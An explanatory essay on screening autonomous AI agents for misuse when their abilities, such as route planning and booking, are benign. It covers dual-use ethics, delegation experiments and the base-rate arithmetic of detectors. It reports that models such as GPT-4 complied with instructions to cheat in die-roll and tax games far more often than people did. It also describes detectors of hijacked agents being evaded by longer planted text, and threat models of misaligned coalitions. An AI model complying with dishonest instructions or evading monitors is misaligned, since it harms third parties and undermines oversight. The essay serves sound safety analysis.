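# Screening autonomous agents for misuse when the capability itself is benign

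## What it means to screen an agent, and why ordinary abilities make it hard

An AI agent is a software system that pursues a goal over many steps by using tools, such as a web browser, a phone, a code terminal or a vehicle. Screening an agent for misuse means deciding, before or during use, whether to allow, limit, refuse or report what someone does with it. Screening is easiest when a harmful use needs an unusual ability, because the supplier can restrict that ability without restricting the others. But general-purpose agents mostly offer ordinary abilities, such as finding routes, making plans and operating software, which a person planning an attack needs for much the same reasons as a person running errands.

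Definitions of an agent differ between fields. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 30 widely used products and included only systems with four properties. An agent had to be autonomous enough to do most of a task alone, though it could still depend on its user for critical decisions. It had to pursue a broad goal by breaking it into smaller ones, which in practice meant making at least three tool calls without step-by-step instructions. It needed write access to a computer so that it could change things outside the conversation. It also had to handle vague instructions and unfamiliar tasks.

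Write access matters a great deal for misuse. A chatbot usually does harm only once a person acts on its output, such as by running malicious code it wrote, whereas an agent can break into a website directly. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), agents also often comply with harmful requests more readily than the same language models do when run as chatbots. Suppliers publish little evidence of how far this holds for their own products. Staufer and colleagues found agent-specific safety evaluations for only four of the 30 agents they examined.

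An agent's wide range of uses creates a different difficulty, which lawmakers have already encountered. The European Union's AI Act puts its heaviest duties on "high-risk" systems, and whether a system counts as high-risk depends partly on its intended use. Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026) point out in *Regulating AI Agents* that an agent's general-purpose design makes its context of use hard to determine in advance. A supplier screening for misuse has the same problem, because it releases the agent before users have decided what to do with it.

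### Three ordinary abilities

Navigation means finding places and working out how to reach them. In March 2026 Google Maps added Ask Maps, which uses Google's Gemini models to answer questions in everyday language. A driver can name a few destinations and get suggested stops, directions and arrival times (Daniel, *How we're reimagining Maps with Gemini*, 2026). The same update showed the tradeoffs between routes, such as a faster road with a toll, and suggested where to park. By November Ask Maps could build an itinerary with a numbered pin for each stop and a daily schedule for long trips (Steele, *Google Maps expands Ask Maps with itineraries, list search, and appointment booking*, 2026).

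Planning means arranging steps so that they fit together within limits of time, money and place. In *How Gemini plans such detailed vacation itineraries for you*, Armstrong (2026) uses the example of a trip to Kyoto. Gemini draws prices, reviews and locations from Google's map, flight and hotel services and groups activities by neighbourhood. With the traveller's permission, it also fits the plan around bookings in their email.

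Tool use means operating other software on the user's behalf. Gemini Spark, a personal agent that Armstrong describes in the same article, compares rental cars, opens an airline's website in Chrome, searches for flights and starts filling in the booking form. It then returns the page to the traveller, who presses "book". A related feature, Gemini Agent, can browse websites where the user has signed in and make restaurant reservations. Google's *Use Gemini Agent for multi-step tasks in Gemini Apps* limits it to adults in the United States with a personal Google account. The company can learn very little from these requirements about what any user wants.

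All three are benign capabilities, meaning abilities that nobody built for harm and whose uses are overwhelmingly harmless. This definition depends only on how people use an ability, so it doesn't require settling the philosophical dispute over whether any tool is really neutral.

### The caterer and the attacker

Suppose two people each ask an agent to find a street event that will draw a big crowd this weekend, rent a van for the day, and plan a route to it. One is a caterer who wants to sell food there, and the other intends to attack the crowd.

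The agent searches event listings, compares expected attendance, and looks for a van of a suitable size at a reasonable price. Then it works out when to leave, which roads will be closed and how close the van can get. The right next step never depends on the user's purpose. The caterer has a commercial reason to care about the size of the crowd and about getting a large vehicle near it, though the same interests look sinister in hindsight when they are the attacker's. If the agent asks what the van is for, the attacker can also say it is for catering.

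The van is as ordinary as the rest. In February 2026 the car-sharing company Turo launched an app inside ChatGPT, OpenAI's assistant, that finds vehicles to match a trip the customer describes. Turo's *Reinventing the travel journey from trip planning to trip booking* (2026) includes a sample request for a seven-seat minivan for a family going to Walt Disney World. Customers finish the booking on Turo's website or app, so Turo may be able to check things that the agent's supplier cannot.

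The handover also leaves the final decision to the user, who can review the purchase and decline it if the agent has made a mistake. This safeguard does not stop a user who intends to use the purchase to do harm.

Real attackers are often less careful than the one in this example. They may say something revealing in an earlier conversation or ask a follow-up question that no caterer would ask. The example omits such slips because a careful attacker can avoid them, and screening that depends on them will mainly catch careless attackers.

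Some requests are easier to screen because they describe the harm. Ransomware, for example, is malicious software that locks or encrypts a victim's files until the victim pays. If someone tells an agent to write a program that encrypts a company's files and then displays a demand for payment, the supplier can refuse based on the request alone, without knowing anything about the person. Refusing also turns away few legitimate users, since hardly anyone outside security research has an honest need for working ransomware.

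Many requests are less suspicious than one for ransomware but more suspicious than one for a van and a route. *Protecting Society from AI Misuse* (Anderljung and Hazell, 2023) gives the example of a user who asks for the most effective ways to hack a particular network. The user could be a criminal or a professional hired to find the network's weaknesses, and the model's developer often lacks the context to tell which. The word "hack" is at least a reason to look more closely, whereas a request for a van and a route offers no such reason.

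AI developers do try to judge what users intend. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025), a paper from OpenAI, includes instructions for a model that grades a user's latest message as definitely benign, unclear, or definitely malicious. Its examples of unclear messages include a request for code to recover one's own account, which could also be used to break into someone else's. In the van example, the caterer and the attacker sent the same words, so they should get the same grade if their earlier conversations were equally bland. Grading the message benign would help the attacker, but grading it unclear would commit the supplier to treating a vast number of ordinary travel requests as unclear too.

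In *OpenSafeIntent*, Uppaal, Lyu and colleagues (2026) tested models on this kind of ambiguity. They wrote 115 sets of prompts, each containing a benign, an ambiguous and a malicious version of one task. Within each set, they kept the subject, level of detail and complexity as constant as they could so that only the framing of intent changed. They also added four rewordings of every ambiguous prompt. The models often failed to stay safe across all three versions of a task, and a small change in the wording of an ambiguous prompt could turn a safe response into an unsafe one.

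That is discouraging, because the test is in one respect easier than the caterer's case. Human annotators agreed that the malicious version of every prompt showed malicious intent, so the text contained evidence a model could use. The attacker who wants a van gives no such evidence, so even a model that scored perfectly on the benchmark would have no basis for treating the attacker differently from the caterer.

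### Misuse, dual use and Ngo's objection

Misuse is the intentional use of a system to cause harm. The definition that Anderljung and Hazell adopt is close to this, and they spell out that it excludes accidents and incompetence. They also concede that people disagree about what counts as harmful, which makes misuse a political concept at its edges; an attack on a crowd is nowhere near the edge. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, prefer the term "malicious use" and treat it separately from malfunctions, in which a system fails to operate as its developer or user intended. When an agent plans the attacker's route correctly, nothing has malfunctioned. (A stranger who hijacks someone else's agent misuses it too, but then the account holder is a victim, and checking the account holder's intentions would not help.)

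Dual use means having both beneficial and harmful uses or, in export control, both civil and military ones. The term causes some confusion because writers apply it to different things. Bengio and colleagues apply it to fields of research, such as work that could yield either medicines or biological weapons. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* and the benchmark by Uppaal and colleagues use it to describe a single message whose purpose is unclear. An ability such as navigation can be dual use in the broad sense even though almost every message that calls on it is innocent.

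In *Reframing AGI Threat Models* (2024), Richard Ngo, drawing on research done at OpenAI, argued that the category of misuse is a poor guide to the risks of agents. AI safety researchers usually distinguish misuse from misalignment, in which an AI system acts against the intentions of the people it is supposed to serve. Ngo proposed dropping the distinction because people will misuse an agent by telling it to go off and do something alone, rather than by operating it as they would a tool. He said that events then look much as they would if the agent had gone wrong unprompted, "except for the very first bit".

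Ngo's technical argument is that the same work tends to help against both misaligned AI and misuse. A company that records what its agents do, in case they misbehave, has built much of what it needs to watch for malicious users. Detecting an AI system that will one day change how it behaves resembles detecting a backdoor, a hidden trigger planted in a model. Ngo's political argument is that who is acting matters more than whether a human or a machine is in charge. Terrorists with a biological weapon and a state with a biological weapons programme both count as misuse, yet they may call for opposite policies on releasing AI models openly. Ngo would group the threats as "misaligned coalitions" of humans and AIs that try to seize power illegitimately, usually without asking whether a human or an AI leads them.

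Grace (2020) had already questioned the categories in *Misalignment and misuse*, finding them less helpful when applied to particular scenarios. In one example, an AI system gives a group of people what they want at the expense of distant or future resources that the group neither owns nor cares about. Nobody in that scenario has to want the damage, and the system has not disobeyed anyone.

Ngo seems right about much of the machinery, and a supplier has no reason to build two monitoring systems where one would do. For screening, though, the "very first bit" is most of the problem. The caterer's agent and the attacker's agent take the same steps, and each does what its user asked. They differ only in what their users intend to do afterwards, so a framework that sets the user's part aside discards the one fact that could separate them. The idea of a coalition seizing power also poorly describes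 an attack by one person with a rented van.

Measures against misalignment and measures against misuse can also conflict. *Misalignment or misuse*, a paper by Leonard Dung and a co-author for the journal *Philosophical Studies*, argues that many current techniques for aligning AI systems plausibly increase the risk of catastrophic misuse. The paper concerns systems far more powerful than a travel planner, and it holds that alignment need not have this effect in principle. But the mechanism also applies on a small scale, because an agent that carries out its user's wishes more faithfully is more useful to both the caterer and the attacker. Someone who treated the two dangers as one would have difficulty noticing that a measure against misalignment had made misuse easier.

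### What a supplier can screen

If the request is innocent on its face, the supplier has to find some other place to intervene. Anderljung and Hazell discuss limits on which models exist, on what people may use them for and on who may use them, and they suggest watching a user's behaviour across many outputs. Separating the purpose a user declares from the task the user actually sets gives five things to screen:

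- The ability: the supplier removes or weakens it for everybody, much as drone makers program their products to hover in place at certain virtual boundaries.
- The purpose: the supplier asks what the user wants the agent for and decides on the answer.
- The task: the supplier judges the particular request, along with the steps the agent would take to fulfil it.
- The user: the supplier finds out who is asking and gives some people less access than others, or none.
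- Conduct over time: the supplier looks across many requests for a pattern that no single request would show.

Each of these burdens honest users somewhat. Anderljung and Hazell call the balance between the harm a restriction prevents and the legitimate value it destroys the Misuse-Use Tradeoff. This balance is especially hard to strike for benign capabilities, because honest users vastly outnumber attackers, so wrongly flagging even a small fraction of legitimate uses as misuse affects many people.

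The alternative is target hardening, which protects potential targets with measures such as street barriers or software patches. It can therefore work even when nobody has distinguished the attacker from the caterer.

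## Can an ability be harmless in itself?

A supplier could stop the attacker from planning a route by removing route planning for everybody. Hardly anyone would want that, and the usual objection runs roughly as follows:

1. Nearly all uses of the ability are harmless.
2. When harm does happen, it comes from the user's intention.
3. A restriction costs honest users as much as it costs misusers.

Society should therefore govern the misuse and leave the ability alone.

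Scientists have often defended their own work in a similar way. In *The dual-use problem, scientific isolationism and the division of moral labour*, Douglas (2014) uses the term "scientific isolationism" for the view that scientists may make decisions about their research without morally judging how people are likely to use the results. This kind of defence is persuasive for route planning but much less so for designing viruses, even though most people who alter viruses also mean well.

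### Common uses and rare disasters

A few harmful uses of an ability can outweigh a far larger number of harmless ones. *Ethical and Philosophical Consideration of the Dual-use Dilemma in the Biological Sciences* (Miller and Selgelid, 2007) discusses a group of Australian scientists who wanted an infectious contraceptive for mice, which periodically overrun parts of the country. The group spliced a single gene into a mild mousepox virus, and the altered virus killed both naturally resistant and vaccinated mice. A similar change might allow smallpox to overcome its vaccine. Standard textbooks describe the technique, but anyone who wanted to try it on smallpox would first have to obtain the virus, which officially exists in only two facilities.

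Miller and Selgelid use the term "dual-use dilemma" for cases where researchers mean no harm, but "secondary users" may use the results for purposes the researchers never intended. They presume in favour of research because they consider knowledge and free inquiry good in themselves. They suggest a crude measure of danger, which multiplies the probability of a bad outcome by how bad it would be. On that measure, a long record of harmless experiments does not show that the next one is worth the risk. Anderljung and Hazell apply the same idea in their formula for the Misuse-Use Tradeoff, which includes the average harm per misuse as well as the number of misuses.

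Severity can also mislead unless we count only the harm the ability adds. An attacker without a route planner could use a paper map, so the planner adds very little to the harm of an attack on a crowd. But someone trying to make a vaccine-resistant virus might get nowhere without the technique. The probabilities are also hard to estimate. Miller and Selgelid doubt that anyone could realistically have foreseen that a project on mouse contraception could lead to a more dangerous smallpox, and they point out that terrorists, scientists and security services keep reacting to one another.

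Concern about rare misuse, taken to its limit, would cover almost everything. *How Dual Use Puts Research Under the Microscope*, in Issues in Science and Technology, reports that Norwegian law classifies scanning electron microscopes as dual use because they can examine the aluminium alloys in centrifuges that enrich nuclear material. The article adds that laboratories all over the world have these microscopes, and that a university rector compared them to a knife and fork. *Google "Toaster Laser"*, in the same magazine, notes that even a toaster can have a military application and asks how anyone could regulate access if all technology is dual use.

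Forge (2009), in *A Note on the Definition of "Dual Use"*, tries to keep the category small enough to be useful by requiring more than the possibility of a bad use. An item whose primary purpose is not weapons counts as dual use if there is a sufficiently high risk that someone will use it to design or produce a weapon, or a sufficiently great threat that someone will use it in an improvised one. A threat requires a group that intends the bad use, so the classification changes with time and place. Forge counts scissors as dual use between the airport security screen and the baggage hall. He also notes that the threat of car bombs in Northern Ireland had fallen over the previous ten years, and he assumes that Iceland faced none.

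Forge's most relevant example is ammonium nitrate, a common fertiliser that bomb-makers also use. Farmers surely account for nearly all of its use, yet Australia and Saudi Arabia regulate its supply. Forge would leave out things that have many uses and are readily available, because nobody can control their supply and the label would achieve nothing. He admits that this is unsatisfactory, since it doesn't settle how hard a government should try before giving up. Still, the fertiliser shows that an item can pass the test of overwhelmingly harmless use and still be reasonable to control.

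### Whether tools are neutral

There is a long philosophical argument for the claim that harm comes from the user's intention, usually made about guns. In 2014 the philosopher Joseph Pitt defended the view that technology is morally neutral. According to the reconstruction in *Technology and Neutrality* (Heyndels, 2023), Pitt argued that an artefact could embody moral values only if people could identify those values in it empirically, and that they cannot. He took a value to be someone's endorsement of a preferred state of affairs, where the endorsement motivates action. Heyndels agrees with an earlier critic that this definition comes close to assuming the conclusion, because only people endorse things, so by definition no object could contain a value.

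Heyndels replies that a purely physical description of an artefact leaves out what makes it an artefact. Describing a hammer as a hammer requires mentioning what its makers meant it to do. Researchers can discover such functions from ordinary evidence, much as biologists discover the functions of organs, and the values follow from the functions. A clear example is a city bench with spikes that keep homeless people off it. Heyndels also counts harmful functions that the makers never intended.

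The political theorist Langdon Winner, the best-known opponent of neutrality, argued in *Do Artifacts Have Politics?* (1980) that people can judge machines and structures by how they embody power and authority, as well as by their efficiency and side effects. His famous example was the bridges that the New York planner Robert Moses built over parkways. Their design supposedly made parts of the area harder to reach by public transport. Later scholars disputed the history, but Heyndels thinks the dispute matters less than it seems, because Pitt claims that artefacts *cannot* embody values, and a merely possible bridge that did so would refute this.

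The debate over whether technology is morally neutral matters very little to a supplier deciding what to restrict. Opponents of neutrality need only show that some artefacts carry values, so they can agree with Pitt that a route planner is neutral. And someone who thinks nerve gas is morally neutral would still want access to it restricted. It is more useful to ask how strongly a tool lends itself to harm, which is a factual question. Edge's *Technologies Have Biases* gives the example that people have killed with both guns and pillows, but guns are far more biased towards killing.

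Someone who intends harm also needs the means to do it. Anderljung and Hazell describe misuse as needing a combination of abilities, some from AI and some from elsewhere. Someone with a design for a toxin, for example, still needs ingredients and a way to make it. For much of history, people who intended harm often needed help from others, who could ask questions, refuse or go to the police. An agent can take over some of the helpers' work. It can also repeat that work many more times than one person could, which matters when harm grows with volume, as in fraud.

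### Handing dishonest tasks to people and to machines

Researchers have compared how people and AI models respond when someone asks them to cheat. *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, *Nature*, 2025) reports 13 experiments. Most used a standard test of honesty in which participants see ten die rolls and report the results. They earn one US cent for every point they report, so they can earn more by lying.

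In the first experiment, 597 people either reported die rolls themselves or had a simple program do it. About 95% of those who reported for themselves were honest. Among people who had to give the program an explicit rule for each roll, such as "if the die shows 2, report 6", about 75% were honest. Others chose a set of example reports for the program to learn from, and about half of them chose the honest set. The last group set a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit", and only about 15% chose full accuracy. A second experiment with 801 people, in which delegating was optional, produced very similar results.

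These results are awkward for the view that all the harm comes from the user's intention. Köbis and colleagues assigned people to the different conditions at random, so the groups should have been about equally honest to begin with. The means of giving instructions changed what people asked for. A dial let them profit from cheating without ever saying that they wanted it, and an agent that accepts a vague goal offers much the same comfort. (This probably matters more for ordinary people tempted to cheat than for someone who has already decided to attack a crowd.)

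The researchers then asked 390 people to write instructions for a person and for a chatbot. Another 975 people and OpenAI's GPT-4 received these instructions, and the people could earn a bonus for doing what the writers intended. Further experiments replaced the die with a tax game, in which people earned money by sorting numbers and then declared their income, knowing that a 35% tax would go to the Red Cross.

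People and models nearly always followed honest instructions, but models were more likely to comply when told to cheat as much as possible. *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behavior*, a summary from the Max Planck Institute for Human Development, which led the research, reports that 42% of people complied in the die-roll task, while GPT-4 complied 93% of the time. In the tax game, the figures were 26% and 61%. The gap persisted when the researchers gave each kind of helper the instructions meant for the other, so it did not come from how people addressed machines.

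Other models behaved similarly. In a separate run of the die-roll task without added safeguards, GPT-4, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet complied with 98% of requests for full cheating, and Llama 3.3 with 79%. Köbis and colleagues then tested three warnings, ranging from a general reminder about fairness to a flat ban on misreporting die rolls, and placed each either in the system's standing instructions or at the end of the user's message. GPT-4 became mostly honest under all of them. The three newer models mostly kept cheating unless the flat ban came at the end of the user's message. A supplier can write such a ban only if it knows in advance which dishonest act to forbid, and it is hard to think of an equivalent ban for renting a van.

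The tax game also gives a less flattering picture of the human helpers than the headline figures do. When told to hide all the income, 35% of people declared every cent, and GPT-4 did so equally often. But 39% of people cheated partway, compared with 4% for GPT-4. Human reluctance in this game reduced the amount of cheating but did not make complete honesty more common.

Several features of the experiments limit what they can show about agents. The stakes were tiny: a complete liar in the first experiment gained 25 cents, because everyone saw the same rolls, which added up to 35. The participants were Americans recruited online, and the models are now old. Köbis and colleagues note that their tasks left out collusion and other social complications. The models also didn't have to use tools or carry out a long task. The experiment assigned helpers, whereas real criminals choose theirs. In a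 supplementary study, people who could choose a helper based on its record preferred dishonest ones, whether human or machine, and were more likely to pick a fully dishonest machine than a fully dishonest person.

The most important limit of these experiments is that the dishonesty was visible in the instructions. One instruction asked the helper to "please cheat for the maximum", so a helper who read it knew what was wrong. Someone who asks for a van and a route does not reveal a harmful purpose, if there is one. A human travel agent would have made the booking too, so using an AI agent does not remove a refusal. A clerk at a rental desk might notice something odd about the customer, but the experiments did not test that. They are better evidence about fraud, where a bookkeeper or an assistant can often see what the boss is asking for. Even for fraud, Köbis and colleagues acknowledge that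 delegating to a machine may leave more evidence than delegating to a person.

### Who pays for a restriction

Removing an ability probably hurts honest users more than misusers. A caterer loses a convenience, while an attacker has a stronger motive to find a substitute, such as buying a map. Instead of withdrawing an ability, suppliers can limit what it does or who can use it.

A model's owner can limit how much of an ability people get. Anderljung and Hazell discuss drug-discovery models, which can design poisons as well as medicines. The owner could keep the model on its own servers, block any design above a certain toxicity, and approve exceptions for researchers who work on countermeasures. Most drug developers would lose little, since they already try to avoid toxic compounds.

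This works because the dangerous designs lie at one end of a scale. Route planning has no such scale. An attacker and a delivery driver need equally good routes, so making routes worse would hinder both. Limits on volume can sometimes help when limits on quality can't, for instance against someone sending thousands of fraudulent emails, but they wouldn't stop an attack with one van, which needs only one route.

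Suppliers can also vary access by user. Anderljung and Hazell suggest checking customers' identities against lists of known scammers and potential terrorists. Miller and Selgelid add that more security doesn't always reduce freedom by the same amount, because sometimes it just costs money. They recommend looking for a third option that avoids the dilemma, such as publishing a finding in a form that only people with security clearance could replicate, but concede that there won't always be one. The supplier of a route planner would have to check every user, and an attacker with a clean record would still pass.

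Besides its three stated premises, the argument assumes that governing the misuse will work. Often it does. Anderljung and Hazell observe that law enforcement mostly finds and punishes crimes instead of preempting them, and that later measures can draw on more facts, such as what someone did with a model's output. They make an exception for nuclear weapons. Defending against these is difficult and retaliation risks escalation, so governments try to stop others from acquiring them at all. Punishment also does little to deter an attacker who expects to die.

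Anderljung and Hazell therefore favour restricting an ability when measures at other stages are insufficient, the potential harm is high, and a targeted restriction is available. A planned attack on a crowd may well meet the first two conditions, but route planning fails the third because no restriction would hinder the attacker more than the caterer. That is the main reason to leave route planning unrestricted. How rare attackers are and where their intentions come from matter much less.

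### Five hard cases

An ability points to harm to the extent that wanting it is evidence of wanting to hurt someone. A satellite-navigation receiver hardly points to harm, because nearly everyone wants to know where they are. Heyndels quotes the mathematician Hannah Fry as saying that GPS was invented to launch nuclear missiles and now helps deliver pizzas. Military use came first and civilian use second, which reverses the usual order of a dual-use dilemma. The technology's origin is therefore a poor guide to how someone will use a receiver today, although export controls do cover some receivers.

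Wanting a car is not suspicious in itself, but any car has enough weight and speed to injure people. Governments already restrict driving through licences and registration, but mainly to prevent accidents and trace vehicles. A driving test measures whether someone can control a car, which an attacker can do as well as anyone.

An agent that fills in web forms is harder to classify, because whether it is harmless depends on how many forms it submits. A request for help with one benefits claim or job application gives no cause for concern. In 2019 a Harvard student used GPT-2, an early language model, to submit 1,001 comments to a public consultation on Idaho's Medicaid health programme. Anderljung and Hazell report that officials took the comments seriously until the student told them how they had been written. Partly in response, the US government's portal for comments on federal rules added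 CAPTCHAs, the puzzles that websites use to keep automated programs out. This protected the form without restricting the language model. But a CAPTCHA blocks automation whatever its purpose, so it also obstructs an agent helping one person submit one sincere comment.

A tool that finds flaws in software gives some reason to look more closely, because an attacker needs to find a flaw before exploiting it, but defenders also need to find it before they can repair it. Anderljung and Hazell even suggest that defenders with such tools could eventually become invulnerable, if it is possible to write code without flaws. Taking the tool away from everyone would leave existing flaws in place for attackers who have other ways to find them. The two kinds of user usually differ in whether they have permission to test the software, and a supplier can at least ask for evidence of that permission.

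The lockpick is the tool most suggestive of harm. It is made to open a lock without the key, so every successful use on a working lock gets past something that somebody installed to keep people out. Locksmiths, hobbyists and people who have lost their keys have good reasons to want one, but burglars want one for the same function. However, a lockpick opens only one door at a time, and the burglar has to be there. A single flaw in a widely used program can expose every computer that runs it, so a supplier could reasonably restrict the flaw-finding tool more tightly than the lockpick, even though a request for the flaw-finding tool is less suspicious.

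## The arithmetic of catching rare misuse

A supplier that flags suspicious requests needs to know how often its flags will be right. That depends on how well it can tell misuse from ordinary use and on the base rate, the share of all uses that are misuse before screening. When the base rate is very low, even a detector that rarely makes mistakes can be wrong almost every time it flags a request.

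Computer security researchers faced this problem long before AI agents existed. In *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, Axelsson (1999) argued that the false alarm rate is the limiting factor in the performance of intrusion detection systems.

### How often a flag is right

Suppose people run 10 million sessions with an agent, and 100 of them are misuses. (These numbers are invented, and the real share is probably lower for attacks with rented vans.) The supplier's detector flags 95% of misuses (its true-positive rate) and 1% of legitimate sessions (its false-positive rate).

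Bayes' rule gives the probability that a flagged session is a misuse:

P(misuse | flag) = P(flag | misuse) × P(misuse) ÷ P(flag)

A flag can come from a misuse or from a legitimate use, so P(flag) is the sum of the two possibilities. If *b* is the base rate, *t* the true-positive rate and *f* the false-positive rate, the rule becomes:

P(misuse | flag) = *bt* ÷ (*bt* + (1 − *b*)*f*)

In the example, the detector flags 95 misuses and 99,999 legitimate sessions, so about one flag in 1,054 (0.1%) is correct. Axelsson's point is that the false-positive rate limits this share. Catching all 100 misuses would barely change it, but cutting the false-positive rate to 0.1% would raise it to nearly 1%.

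The same rule is easier to use with odds. The odds of misuse after a flag equal the odds before it multiplied by the likelihood ratio, *t*/*f*. Here the ratio is 95, so a flag raises the odds from 1 to 99,999 to 95 to 99,999, or about 1 to 1,053. The flag is strong evidence, but the starting odds were so low that the session is still almost certainly innocent.

Assuming a likelihood ratio of 95 is optimistic for benign capabilities. A detector that uses only the words of a request flags the caterer and the attacker equally often, so its likelihood ratio is 1.

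Even when the content contains evidence, the ratio can be modest. *BioFirewall* (2026) reports how often AI models refused to engage with biological sequences they had to screen. Claude Opus 4.8 refused 76% of toxins and 7% of benign sequences, a ratio of 11.5, while Claude Sonnet 5's ratio was only 2.2. A refusal isn't quite a judgment that a sequence is dangerous, but a supplier that treated refusals as flags would get evidence of about that strength.

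### Why test scores flatter detectors

Developers usually test detectors on collections that contain far more misuse than real traffic does. *Who Wrote This?* (2026) shows how much this matters, using a detector that catches 95% of AI-written essays and wrongly flags 5% of human-written ones. If half the essays are AI-written, 95% of its flags are correct. If 1% are AI-written, only about 16% of the same detector's flags are correct.

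In *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*, Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki (2026) audited 11 evaluations of systems that look for compromised or abnormal agents. Attacks or anomalies made up between 16% and 86% of the test samples, and no evaluation varied that share. They then tested several detectors of their own. One scored well on a standard measure of how well a detector ranks attacks above harmless sessions, but with attacks in 2% of sessions it would raise 12.2 false alerts for every true one. At the base rate in the example above, it would raise about 25,000 false alerts for every true one. These detectors look for agents that a stranger has hijacked rather than for malicious account holders, but the same arithmetic applies to both.

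*Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi, 2026) reports how many harmful cases a monitor catches while flagging fewer than 10% of harmless ones. It avoids F1, a common score, because F1 changes with the proportion of harmful cases in the test. The paper's measure is a fairer way to compare monitors, but a supplier could not run a monitor at the 10% limit, because it would flag about a million sessions in the example.

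In deployment, a monitor's flags for the gravest events may all be false for a long time. OpenAI grades its agents' behaviour for signs of misalignment from 0 to 4, and its system card for GPT-6 Astra (2026) reports that level 4 has appeared only as a false positive or in synthetic tests. That monitor is meant to catch misbehaving models rather than misusers, but it illustrates how little a supplier can learn from experience about whether a detector of very rare events works.

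### Adding a second check

A natural remedy is to run a second check on every flagged session and act only if both checks flag it. Suppose the second check has the same error rates as the first and is independent of it, meaning that an error by one doesn't make an error by the other more likely. The likelihood ratios then multiply, giving 95 × 95, or 9,025. About 90 misuses and 1,000 legitimate sessions remain flagged, so roughly 8% of the flags are correct. A third independent check would raise this to about 90%, but only 86 of the 100 misuses would be flagged by all three.

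Real checks are seldom independent. *Agentic Security* (2026) finds that a second AI judge helps less the more it repeats the first one's errors, and adds nothing when their errors overlap completely. The loss is steep when misuse is rare. If the second check in the example repeats a tenth of the first check's false flags and judges the rest independently, about 10,900 legitimate sessions remain flagged, and the share of flags that are right falls from 8% to 0.8%.

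Using models from different companies helps less than one might hope, because their errors are often correlated. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models on multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with a third by chance. More accurate models shared more of their errors, even when they came from different companies and had different designs. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found a similar pattern in forecasting, where the errors of three companies' models had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with the 0.1 to 0.3 typical among human forecasters. Neither study measured this for misuse detection, but they make independence a poor default assumption.

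Checks can also share errors because the request itself is ambiguous. A security tester's honest request looks like an attacker's to any reader, human or machine, so changing the reader doesn't remove the ambiguity. Looking at different evidence helps more. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) found in *Constitutional Classifiers++* that a small detector reading a model's internal activity picked up signals that a separate classifier reading the text missed, and that the two together were more robust than either alone. A rental company's record of a customer would differ even more, because it contains facts that aren't in the conversation.

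A supplier could also raise a flag when either check detects misuse. If the checks are independent, this would catch 99.75% of misuses but nearly double the false flags, to about 199,000. *The Probabilistic Foundations of Surveillance Failure* (2025) describes the same effect in systems that search for terrorists or fraudsters, where monitoring more attributes causes more innocent people to match a suspicious profile by chance.

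### The Misuse-Use Tradeoff

The share of flags that are right does not settle whether screening is worthwhile, because a missed misuse and a wrongly stopped session can differ enormously in cost. Anderljung and Hazell account for this in their formula for the Misuse-Use Tradeoff:

Misuse-Use Tradeoff = Value Ratio × Targetedness Ratio

Value Ratio = (number of misuses ÷ number of uses) × (average harm of a misuse ÷ average value of a use)

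Targetedness Ratio = (true-positive rate ÷ false-positive rate) × (average effect on misuses ÷ average effect on uses)

"Uses" here means legitimate uses, and both harm and value include effects on third parties. An intervention's effect on misuses is the fraction of harm it removes from each misuse it catches, and its effect on uses is the fraction of value it removes from each legitimate use it wrongly catches.

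Anderljung and Hazell define the Targetedness Ratio in their prose as the percentage fall in the value of uses divided by the percentage fall in the harm from misuse, but their equation is the inverse. The equation is the version to use, because they later treat a high ratio as desirable, which makes sense only if the fall in harm is the numerator.

Multiplied out, the formula is the total harm prevented divided by the total legitimate value lost. A result above 1 means screening does more good than harm, before counting the cost of running it and any loss of privacy.

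Suppose that the average misuse does 50,000 times as much harm as the average legitimate use does good, and that a flag stops either one completely. The Value Ratio is 100 ÷ 9,999,900 × 50,000, or about 0.5. The Targetedness Ratio is 95 ÷ 1, or 95, because a flag's effects on misuse and legitimate use are equal and cancel out. The product is about 47.5. If an average legitimate session does one unit of good, the detector prevents 4.75 million units of harm and about 100,000 units of good.

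Screening can thus be worthwhile even when almost every flag is wrong. It breaks even if a misuse does about 1,053 times as much harm as a use does good, which is also the number of false flags for each true one. But removing the ability from everyone would be a mistake in this example, because it would block every use as well as every misuse. That policy's Targetedness Ratio is therefore 1, and the product is only 0.5.

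The same applies to the caterer. A detector that cannot tell the caterer from the attacker has a Targetedness Ratio of 1, however often it raises flags. Stopping flagged sessions therefore does more harm than good unless the total harm from misuse exceeds the total benefit of legitimate use.

### What the averages leave out

The figure of 50,000 is the weakest part of the calculation. The conclusion holds even if the true figure is 40 times lower, but estimates of rare and extreme harm can easily differ by more than that. The number of misuses matters just as much and is also hard to know, since a supplier can count only the ones it discovers.

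Multiplying averages also assumes that the detector catches the worst misuses as often as the mild ones. A careful attacker may be both more dangerous and harder to detect. If one such attacker's misuse causes most of the harm and is among the five that the detector misses, catching 95% of misuses prevents less than half of the harm.

The losses from stopping legitimate work can be just as uneven. One of the detectors that Abbasi and colleagues tested flagged 12% of ordinary harmless sessions but 39% of harmless sessions that resembled attacks. False flags are therefore likely to fall on people whose honest work looks suspicious, such as security testers, and that work may be unusually valuable. If the wrongly stopped sessions in the example were worth 20 times the average, the product would fall from 47 to about 2.4. When Anthropic launched its Claude Fable 5 model, it blocked almost all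 biology requests. According to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), the model was still unusable for professional biology research after the company had greatly reduced false positives.

The formula also gives the same answer whether 100,000 people lose one session each or 100 people lose 1,000 each. In the second case someone could lose a job, so a supplier that cares about fairness has to consider that case separately.

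Misusers also respond to screening. When Abbasi and colleagues lengthened the text that attackers planted in the test sessions, the same detector's catch rate fell from 77% to 3%. They did not test whether the longer text would still fool the agent. If the detector in the worked example fell to 3%, the product would be 1.5.

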